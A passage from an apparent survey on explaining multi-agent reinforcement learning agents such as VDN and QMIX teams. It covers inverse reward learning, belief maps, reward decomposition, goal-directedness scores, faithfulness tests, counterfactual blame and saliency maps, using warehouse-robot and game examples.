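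However, a difference between two agents' utilities doesn't show that they have different goals. VDN and QMIX train every agent on the same reward, so the difference must come from something else, such as the agents' roles, their observations or, as in the button game, their teammates' behavior during training.

### Three reasons to wait at a door

The same utilities can also arise for different reasons. Engineers could train VDN robots in three warehouses where robot 1 must decide whether to wait or enter without seeing what is behind the door.

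- In the guarding warehouse, robot 1 earns the team 4 by sorting parcels while it waits and 5 by entering. But 80% of the time, a thief slips through the unguarded door and costs the team 5.
- In the collision warehouse, the parcels are worth the same and there are no thieves. But 80% of the time, a cart is passing behind the door, and entering causes a collision that costs 5.
- In the teammate warehouse, the team earns 5 if exactly one robot enters. It earns nothing if both enter, because they block each other, or if neither does. Robot 2 enters in 80% of the replay data.

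| Warehouse | Average reward if robot 1 waits | Average reward if robot 1 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 4 | 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 |
| Collision | 4 | 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 |
| Teammate | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

If robot 1 waited in half of the data, VDN's formula gives it the same utilities in all three warehouses, 2.75 for waiting and −0.25 for entering (with the arbitrary terms set to zero). The warehouse it came from can't be identified from its utilities or its behaviour.

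Engineers can separate the possible causes by changing one at a time, but only if the change affects the robot. If they take the carts away after training, robot 1 has the same history as before and still waits. They can instead retrain it under changed conditions, with these results.

| Change in training | Guarding | Collision | Teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thieves | Enters | Waits | Waits |
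| No carts | Waits | Enters | Waits |
| Robot 2 always stays outside | Waits | Waits | Enters |

The engineers don't need to retrain the robot if it could sometimes see through the door in training. In that case, they can show it an empty passage in the simulator and check whether it enters.

Either test identifies what made waiting worthwhile. In the guarding warehouse, waiting prevented theft, which supports the claim about an intended outcome. This result doesn't establish a lasting goal, because the robot might keep standing at the same door after the goods had moved. In the teammate warehouse, robot 1 waits because robot 2 usually enters, and it isn't guarding anything.

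### From values back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy optimal.

An agent's values can reveal more about its motives than its behaviour does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about the motives of a single agent that observes the full state.

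| What the observer has | What it determines about the reward |
|---|---|
| The true Q-function | The expected reward of every action in every state |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Only that these actions are optimal |
| Recordings of optimal play | Which actions are optimal in the visited states, and very little about other states |

The first row follows from rearranging the equation that Q-learning tries to satisfy:

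$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

This leaves open how the expected reward divides among the possible next states. In the collision warehouse, entering has an expected reward of 1, because it earns 0 when a cart is passing and 5 when none is. A reward of 1.25 with a cart and 0 without one has the same average. Once the carts are gone, entering is worth 5 under the real reward and 0 under the invented one. Waiting is worth 4, so entering is better under the real reward and waiting is better under the invented one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences change between training and deployment, a reward that fits the old Q-function perfectly can give that action any expected reward in deployment. Their proof requires rewards that may depend on the next state, as they do here.

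Per-agent utilities are a worse starting point because they aren't true Q-values. The button game lasts one step, so the equation returns each agent's utility as its reward. For the pair with utilities of 5.625 and −4.375 for pressing, it would imply that agent 1 is strongly motivated to press and agent 2 to avoid pressing, although both trained on the same reward of 1. The equation would recover the team's reward from an accurate joint value, but the engineers already know that reward because they wrote it.

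Even if we know the training reward, we may not know what a trained agent is after, because the agent may pursue its goal badly. In the three-action game, the VDN agents avoided A and earned 0 instead of 8. They could be aiming for a high payoff and failing to coordinate, or aiming to avoid A and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for human behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and prove that any reward can produce any behaviour with a suitable planner.

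Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, they argue, because some of the simplest are useless. One combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. "The robot waits because it wants to wait" is an explanation of this kind, as is any account that treats a utility as the strength of a desire. Such explanations fit every choice without identifying its purpose. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner fits the behaviour equally well, so we can't even tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is pursuing something or avoiding it.

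*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, under stronger assumptions, an observer can resolve the ambiguity about an agent's reward by watching it under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The result assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans, and that the agent chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best, so that its choice frequencies indicate how much better one action is than another. A deployed QMIX agent always takes its highest-valued action, so its choices don't provide this information.

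Engineers have an advantage over someone observing humans because they know the reward and the loss, and they may have kept the replay data. From these they can work out that the VDN agents avoided A because a sum fits that game badly. They could not have worked this out from the utilities alone.

### Recording expected outcomes during training

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, define an agent's intention by the future states that contributed to its Q-values. They argue that no one can recover these states from the Q-values afterwards.

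The proof uses a small example. An agent first moves up or down, then makes a second choice that earns 2 or 1. The better second choice earns 2 on both branches, so moving up and moving down both have a value of 2. The starting position therefore also has a value of 2, and a reader can't tell from that value which branch the agent expects to take.

This does not prove their whole theorem, which covers every task with more than one optimal policy and rules out any explanation constructed after training. Someone with the full table of Q-values and a simulator could follow the greedy actions along each branch and see where they lead. Yau and colleagues reasonably reply that such a simulation shows what the agent will do now, which may differ from what it learned in training. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored games. It stopped taking cards too early because its training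 had exaggerated the chance of going over 21. Simulating real games would not reveal that exaggeration.

Their remedy is to learn a second quantity alongside the Q-values, called a belief map. For each state and action, the map **H** holds the expected number of discounted future visits to every state-action pair. Its update copies the Q-learning update, with a count of 1 for the current pair in place of the reward:

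$$\mathbf{H}(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^{*})-\mathbf{H}(s,a)\big)$$

Here *a*\* is the greedy action in the next state. Multiplying each count by its reward and summing gives exactly the Q-value. This equality holds at the start if both tables begin at zero, and every update preserves it because both tables change by the same rule. In the small example, moving up and moving down both still have a value of 2, but one map contains a visit to the upper branch and the other contains a visit to the lower branch.

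The guarantee does not hold for neural networks because they begin with random weights, but Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative. They tested single agents in blackjack, pole balancing and a taxi task. In the taxi task, comparing the maps of the two best actions revealed two equally good routes.

A belief map would also distinguish the three warehouses. In the guarding warehouse, the map for entering would contain 0.8 more thefts than the map for waiting. It would contain 0.8 more collisions in the collision warehouse and 0.8 more blocked doorways in the teammate warehouse. If robot 2 were later replaced by one that stays outside, the map would still reflect the old robot's behaviour, so it would forecast poorly even though it remained a good account of what robot 1 learned.

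The method would inherit the decomposition's errors if it were applied to a team. Suppose VDN learned a belief map for the three-action game from uniform data. For the joint action A,A, the best fit would be a count of 5/9 for A,A, 2/9 for each of the four combinations in which only one agent plays A, and −1/9 for each of the four combinations without an A. Multiplying these counts by the payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 and adding the results gives −6.22, VDN's ideal joint value for A,A. The map would show that this value is low because it includes the −12 payoffs, which can't occur when both agents play A. But no event can occur −1/9 times, so such a map is more useful for diagnosing a bad fit than for describing an intention.

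### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Another approach divides the value by type of reward, for example into parcels, thefts and collisions. Researchers also call this value decomposition, but it splits one agent's value into components of the reward, whereas VDN splits a team's value among agents. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the value of any fixed policy is the same weighted sum of component values:

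$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} w_c\,Q_c(s,a)$$

For the robots, the difference between waiting and entering breaks down as follows.

| Warehouse | Parcels | Thefts | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Teammate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

An engineer can now say that robot 1 waits in the guarding warehouse because of expected thefts. But the breakdown only distinguishes outcomes that the reward scores separately. If the designers had put thefts and collisions into a single "damage" component, the first two rows would be identical. In the teammate warehouse, the breakdown shows that waiting brings in more parcels, but not that this is because of robot 2.

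MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built this into actor-critic methods for single agents. They also wanted to measure how much each component affects a decision, since a component can have a large value but no effect if it is the same for every action. Their influence metric takes the direction in which the critic pushes the policy, removes one component, and measures how much that push changes:

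$$I_c(s)=\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{a}Q(s,a)-\nabla_{a}Q_{\neg c}(s,a)\big\rVert$$

Here Q¬c is the value without component *c*, and λ is a step size. In a simulated walking task, the reward for moving forward was the most influential component at almost every moment. The penalty for falling had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and again when it got stuck. MacGlashan and colleagues interpret the second case as a preference for standing still over falling.

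Subtracting the two gradients leaves only the removed component's own gradient, so the metric measures how steeply that component changes near the chosen action, and therefore how hard it pulls on the policy. The metric doesn't show what the agent would do without the component, because even a weak pull can determine the action when nothing opposes it.

MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the component values describe what to expect under the current policy, so they don't predict what an agent would do after retraining with different weights. They also warn that an agent's value estimates can be wrong. In a simulated moon landing, for example, the crash component could only be negative or zero, but its learned value was sometimes positive.

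In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of decomposition. They adapted VDN, QMIX and QTRAN to a simulated mobile network in which three agents set the data rates of virtual-reality streams. The reward had components for delay, the share of packets delivered and data rate. In the basic version, each agent has one utility network per component, and QMIX has one mixer per component. Each agent adds up its component utilities for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. The researchers report that packet delivery contributed most to good performance.

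This breaks down the choice faithfully, since the agent adds up these same component utilities when it acts. But with QMIX, the separate mixers cause a problem. Suppose an agent has the utilities below, and the mixers give delay a weight of 1 and packet delivery a weight of 3.

| | Delay | Packet delivery | Agent's sum | Contribution to the joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting X | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
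| Setting Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The agent chooses X, although Y has the higher joint value. The adapted QMIX therefore no longer guarantees IGM, even though every mixer is monotonic. An engineer could correctly say that the agent chose X because of its utility for delay, but not that the team expected to gain most from lower delay.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Some researchers start with a candidate goal and ask how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a candidate goal *U*, they construct a family of policies π_β that pursue *U* with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting member of this family, compared with guessing at random:

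$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)+\log|A|\big)\Big]$$

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as far from chance. Agents score lower on goals that are easy to reach by accident. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, even an optimal agent's score fell.

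MEG doesn't require the agent's utilities, but it does require an environment in which to run other policies. It also can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. Suppose robot 1 always waits in a warehouse that has both thieves and carts. It scores 0.69 for each of three goals: preventing thefts, avoiding collisions and simply standing at the door. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic agent is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. The result therefore depends on which variables the researcher chooses to test.

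They also prove that some means cannot be told apart from ends. If thieves can reach the goods only through the door, robot 1 scores at least as high for keeping thieves out as for protecting the goods. Distinguishing the two goals requires a change in the situation, such as a second entrance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behaviour after such changes, but they leave this for later work.

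*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively because a score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. The scores can still be useful, since one model can predict better than another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the more practical difficulty that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. The VDN agents in the three-action game would score badly for "earn 8" for this reason. The paper proposes combining behavioural tests with examining the agent's internal representations.

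### When agents have separate rewards

Words such as "selfish" and "altruistic" are hard to apply to a VDN or QMIX team. In the StarCraft battles, for example, a soldier that draws fire away from its partner gives up no reward of its own, so its training contained no conflict between its own interest and its partner's.

In mixed-motive tasks, agents have separate rewards that partly conflict. VDN and QMIX don't apply directly to these tasks, because both require a single team reward. Even when each agent's reward is known, its motives may not be. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language models that negotiate in the board game Diplomacy, cites earlier evaluations in which agents with similar rewards differed markedly in how they cooperated and betrayed each other. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) notes that an agent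 that helps another may be altruistic, may expect a favour in return, or may be building a coalition. A test in which the other agent can never return the favour would help to distinguish altruism from the expectation of a favour.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a measure called Intended Cooperation Values, which uses neither rewards nor values. It captures how an agent's action changes its teammates' policies, including how certain their choices become and how well their preferences align. It works in cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive tasks. Despite its name, it measures influence, not intention. If robot 1 blocks a corridor, robot 2 has fewer routes to choose from and its choice becomes more certain, whether or not robot 1 meant to block it. The measure can also miss real help. If robot 1 stops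 a thief while robot 2 is out of sight, robot 2's policy doesn't change, so robot 1 gets no credit.

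## How can these explanations be tested, and what else explains deployed agents?

An engineer can test an explanation by watching the agents or by interfering with them. Watching can establish behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the explanation fits everything an observer records. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter because it requires that the quantity named in the explanation produces the action, so that changing the quantity changes the action.

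*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. If a model is mechanistically faithful, changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" in its reasoning makes the car turn right. The paper proves that such a model's reasoning always fits its actions, but a good fit doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can compute its steering another way and still write a matching justification. In tests on 200 driving scenes, further training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

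QMIX's joint value also fits behaviour without producing it. Logged joint values would be consistent with every choice a greedy team makes. But overwriting them during a test run would change nothing, whereas overwriting an agent's utility can change what it does, because agents choose actions using their own utilities.

### A test for each reading

To test an explanation of a choice, an engineer can change a utility and see whether the action changes. In the advance-or-hold example, agent 1 advances because its utility is 3 for advancing and 1 for holding. If the engineer raises the utility of holding to 4, the agent holds. QMIX agents pass this test by construction.

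A failure would therefore suggest that something other than the utilities affected the action. Holding may not have been a permitted action, or a safety guard may have replaced the agent's choice, as can happen with the speed-limit controllers near Nashville. The test also fails for the utilities inside a FACMAC critic, because a separate policy network chooses the actions.

Passing the test doesn't explain why advancing had a utility of 3. To find out, the engineer has to change what the agent observes, for example by removing an enemy, and check whether its preferred action changes. The MIXRTs and ELV papers report similar experiments, with observations hidden and concepts switched off, but these measured wins instead of changes in individual actions.

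Testing a prediction takes data, because monotonicity constrains the order of joint values but not their level. To check the joint value of one position, the engineer has to save it, including every agent's memory, and replay it many times. If the results have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.4, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 1,600 runs.

Pan and colleagues' 2021 comparison for QMIX averaged over 100 states, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. A stricter test would compare the values state by state. To find the cause of a mismatch, an engineer can repeat the comparison with the original teammates and maps. If the values are wrong there too, the problem arose in training; if not, something that changed afterwards caused it.

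For contribution, the engineer can measure an agent's difference reward by rerunning the episode with a default action in place of the agent's own, and compare it with the mixer's estimate:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}^{*},s)-Q_{tot}\big(\mathbf{h},(\mathbf{a}^{*}_{-i},d_i),s\big)\;\ge\;0$$

Here **a**\* is the greedy joint action and *d_i* is agent *i*'s default action, which must be legal in the game. Monotonicity prevents this estimate from being negative, so QMIX's own values can't be used to detect when a greedy agent is harming the team.

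VDN has the same limitation. In the redundant version of the two-agent repair game, it scores agent 2's repair 30 points higher than leaving the component alone, although a rerun would show that the repair leaves the team 20 points worse off.

Researchers have published reruns of this kind, including the step-by-step Agent Importance measure, but no published study appears to have checked QMIX's weights or joint values against them. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues argue in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that looking only at the team's returns can hide important facts about how agents behave.

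Testing a claim about an agent's motive requires comparing it with another possible motive. For example, if agent 1 advanced while its partner was under attack and the nearest enemy was weak, it may have been trying to draw fire away from its partner or to finish off the enemy.

| Situation | If it wants to draw fire | If it wants to finish off the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Partner under attack, enemy weak | Advances | Advances |
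| Partner under attack, enemy healthy | Advances | Holds |
| Partner safe, enemy weak | Holds | Advances |
| Partner safe, enemy healthy | Holds | Holds |

As with the robot at the door, the engineer has to change one thing at a time, either the partner's danger or the enemy's health, and agent 1 must be able to observe the change. The new situation should also resemble ones from training. Otherwise, an odd action may only mean that the network handles unfamiliar histories badly. If agent 1 advances in all four situations, neither motive explains its behaviour.

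*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested a claim of this kind about a single agent in the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But the highlighting weakened when the researchers moved the wall one way and strengthened when they moved it the other way, so it depended on where the gap was. This removes the evidence that the agent aims at gaps, but it doesn't prove that the agent ignores them, because the researchers measured the highlighting and not the agent's aim.

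| Reading | What QMIX guarantees | What the test needs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Raising a permitted action's utility above all others changes the action | Access to the agent's outputs | Follows from the design |
| Prediction | Nothing about accuracy | Simulator, state and mixer | Published for averages; position-by-position version proposed |
| Contribution | A greedy action's learned contribution is never negative, whatever its real effect | Simulator, plus the mixer for comparison | Reruns published; comparison with QMIX's values proposed |
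| Motive | Nothing | Simulator and at least two rival motives | Related tests published for single agents; proposed for QMIX |

No published study appears to have run all four tests on the same QMIX team.

### Explaining a team from its recorded behaviour

Other methods explain deployed agents without using their values. The method in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) requires only recorded episodes and a list of tasks that the agents can complete. It turns each episode into a diagram. Each box contains a task and the agents that completed it, and an arrow between boxes means that one task came before another.

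Because the agents act without a shared clock, the method infers the order of tasks from each agent's own record. If robot 1 does A and then C, and robot 2 does B and then helps with C, the diagram puts A and B before C but doesn't show whether A or B came first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks in the right order. This guarantees behavioural faithfulness, since it concerns only what the agents did.

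In a search-and-rescue problem with nine agents and seven tasks, the average diagram had 8 boxes, while a baseline with a separate flowchart for each agent had 534. But this comparison favours the diagrams, because each one covers a single episode and the baseline covers 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take about 800 boxes.

The method also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do afterwards. For a "when" question, it compares the points in the recorded episodes where the agents completed the task with other points, and finds the shortest logical condition that separates them. An answer might be that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete. "May" marks conditions whose order is unclear from the recorded episodes.

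Boggess and colleagues tested the diagrams on 20 people and the answers on 21. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the baseline, but they rated the diagrams higher on only one of seven measures. In the test of the answers, participants did better than with the baseline on all three kinds of questions and rated the answers higher on all seven measures. The participants came from university mailing lists and the tasks used simple grid worlds, so engineers overseeing a real system might respond differently.

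These studies show that people can use the explanations, but a clear explanation can still present a coincidence as a cause. If the robots always complete A on their way to C, the method will list A as a requirement, even if they would do C without it. An engineer could check by starting an episode with A removed. Some explanations may also be too vague to help. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the method found no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones.

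The three kinds of questions come from the group's earlier *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which dealt with centrally controlled teams. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the earlier answers describe likely paths rather than a particular run. The newer "when" answers also pool many episodes, so they can't explain why robot 2 turned left a moment ago. The robot's utilities can explain that choice but can't summarise when it usually turns left, so the two kinds of explanation could complement each other. Boggess and colleagues tested agents trained with actor-critic methods, but nothing in their method would prevent its use on a QMIX team.

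### What if one agent had acted differently?

For a single event, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask how the result would have changed if one agent had acted differently. They then separate the part of the change that comes from the agents' later reactions from the part that comes through the environment. Let *Y*₀ be the actual result and *Y*₁ the expected result if the agent had taken the other action. Let *Y_m* be the expected result if the original action stood but all the agents later acted as they would have after the other one. Then

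$$Y_1-Y_0=\underbrace{(Y_m-Y_0)}_{\text{through the agents}}+\underbrace{(Y_1-Y_m)}_{\text{through the environment}}$$

The paper's main example is a simulated patient with sepsis whose treatment fails. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition.

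Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician, and the AI's reactions get the larger share. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted those reactions should bear only 73.5% of the blame. Measuring each agent's effect separately wouldn't work, because in their experiments the separate effects differed from the combined effect by up to 95%.

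This method needs a causal model, since records alone don't determine what would have happened. Suppose a soldier can shoot from the left or the right, and shots from each side hit half the time. One simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a shot from either side as a hit if the number is above 0.5. A second simulator uses the same rule for shots from the left, but counts a shot from the right as a hit if the number is below 0.5. Both simulators produce the same statistics. But if a shot from the left missed, the same random number would make a shot from the right miss in the first simulator and hit in the second.

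Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude such reversals by assumption, and they acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice. The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many agents or long episodes. Their experiments used only a few agents and a few dozen steps.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) learns a causal model from recorded episodes, replaces one agent's actions with random ones for a whole episode, and uses the model to estimate how the other agents would respond. In a small navigation task, replacing agent 2's actions lowered the team's score from 7.69 to 2.36. In a hunting task, replacing agent 1's actions raised the score from 0 to 8.33. Agent 1 was therefore harming the team, which the joint value of a greedy QMIX team could not have shown.

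MACIE is fast, averaging 0.79 seconds per task, but the evidence for its accuracy is weak. Weinberg tested it on agents with preset greedy rules instead of trained policies, in teams of two or three. The learned models had an average R² of 0.71, so they did not capture a good deal of what happened in the simulators. The reported results are also inconsistent in places. In a traffic task, the results table lists negative contributions for all three agents, but the discussion calls these contributions positive.

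MACIE's measure of teamwork, the Synergy Index, also can't show how much agents lose by working together when the team scores 0. The index subtracts the sum of the scores that the agents earn alone from the team's score, then divides by the larger of the two. In the hunting task the team scored 0, so if the separate scores add up to any positive number *S*, the index is (0 − *S*)/*S* = −1. Weinberg interprets the −1 as severe interference between the predators, but the index would be the same whether they lost 1 point or 100.

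### Which observations and parts of the network matter?

If agent 1 advanced because advancing had the highest utility, an engineer may next ask which observations produced that utility. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) treats the observed features as members of a team. It calculates how much each feature contributes, separately, to an agent's behaviour, the outcomes that follow, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes.

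An agent's behaviour, the reward it receives and a prediction of that reward can have different explanations. Suppose a robot takes the left corridor when a light is red and the right one when it is green, and both corridors are equally good. The light fully determines the robot's behaviour, but it has no effect on the reward or on an accurate prediction of it. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work with Shapley values often failed to distinguish between these explanations.

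The calculation requires the agent's output when some features are unknown, and how they are filled in can change the answer. Suppose the light is red half the time, and the robot also sees the light's reflection in a window but ignores it. The robot turns left with probability 1 when the light is red, and with probability 0.5 when both features are unknown. There are two common ways to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

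| How the method fills in an unknown feature | Light | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Infers it from the known features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Draws it independently of the known features | 0.5 | 0 |

Inferring the missing feature gives half the credit to a reflection that the robot ignores. Drawing the feature independently gives the right answer here, but it feeds the network impossible inputs, such as a red light with a green reflection. A trained network may respond to those unpredictably. With either method, the engineer must be able to run the agent's network on altered inputs. Beechey and colleagues developed the framework for single agents that observe the full state, so a version for QMIX would also have to handle each agent's memory.

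Saliency maps are quicker to produce, but they can mislead even when they highlight something the agent uses. In another experiment, Atrey and colleagues studied an agent in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the on-screen score, which suggested that the agent used it to find its way. When the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, the agent did worse by varying amounts, so it did depend on the display. But the highlighting hardly changed, and its changes were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27) with the loss of reward, so the maps couldn't show how the agent was using the score.

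Atrey and colleagues also examined 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Only three of the claims had further experimental support. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game itself.

Researchers with access to the weights can also examine a network's internal activity. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (*Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) propose several ways to do this with trained teams, though they report no experiments of their own. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's activity. If a probe can predict from agent 1's memory whether its partner is under attack, the memory contains that information, but the agent may not use it.

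Activation patching can test whether agent 1 uses information about its partner's danger. An engineer records agent 1's memory in a run where its partner is under attack and copies it into a run where the partner is safe. If agent 1 now advances instead of holding, something in the copied memory caused the change. That may not be the partner's danger, because the memory also contains information about enemy positions and other differences between the runs. The two runs should be as similar as possible apart from whether the partner is under attack.

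Poupart and colleagues also discuss sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into recognisable features, and circuit analysis, which traces the connections behind a particular behaviour. They warn that such methods can create illusions of understanding and that the field lacks reliable ways to evaluate them. They also propose finding groups of agents with similar roles by looking for patterns in QMIX's mixing weights. But the size of those weights depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each agent's utilities, so the groups might not match what the agents do.

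Memory makes experiments on QMIX agents harder. Atrey and colleagues caution that their approach would work poorly for repeated changes to agents with memory. If an engineer removes an enemy halfway through a battle, a QMIX agent still remembers it and may keep acting as though it were there. Making the change at the start of an episode is safer, because the agent's whole history is then consistent with it.
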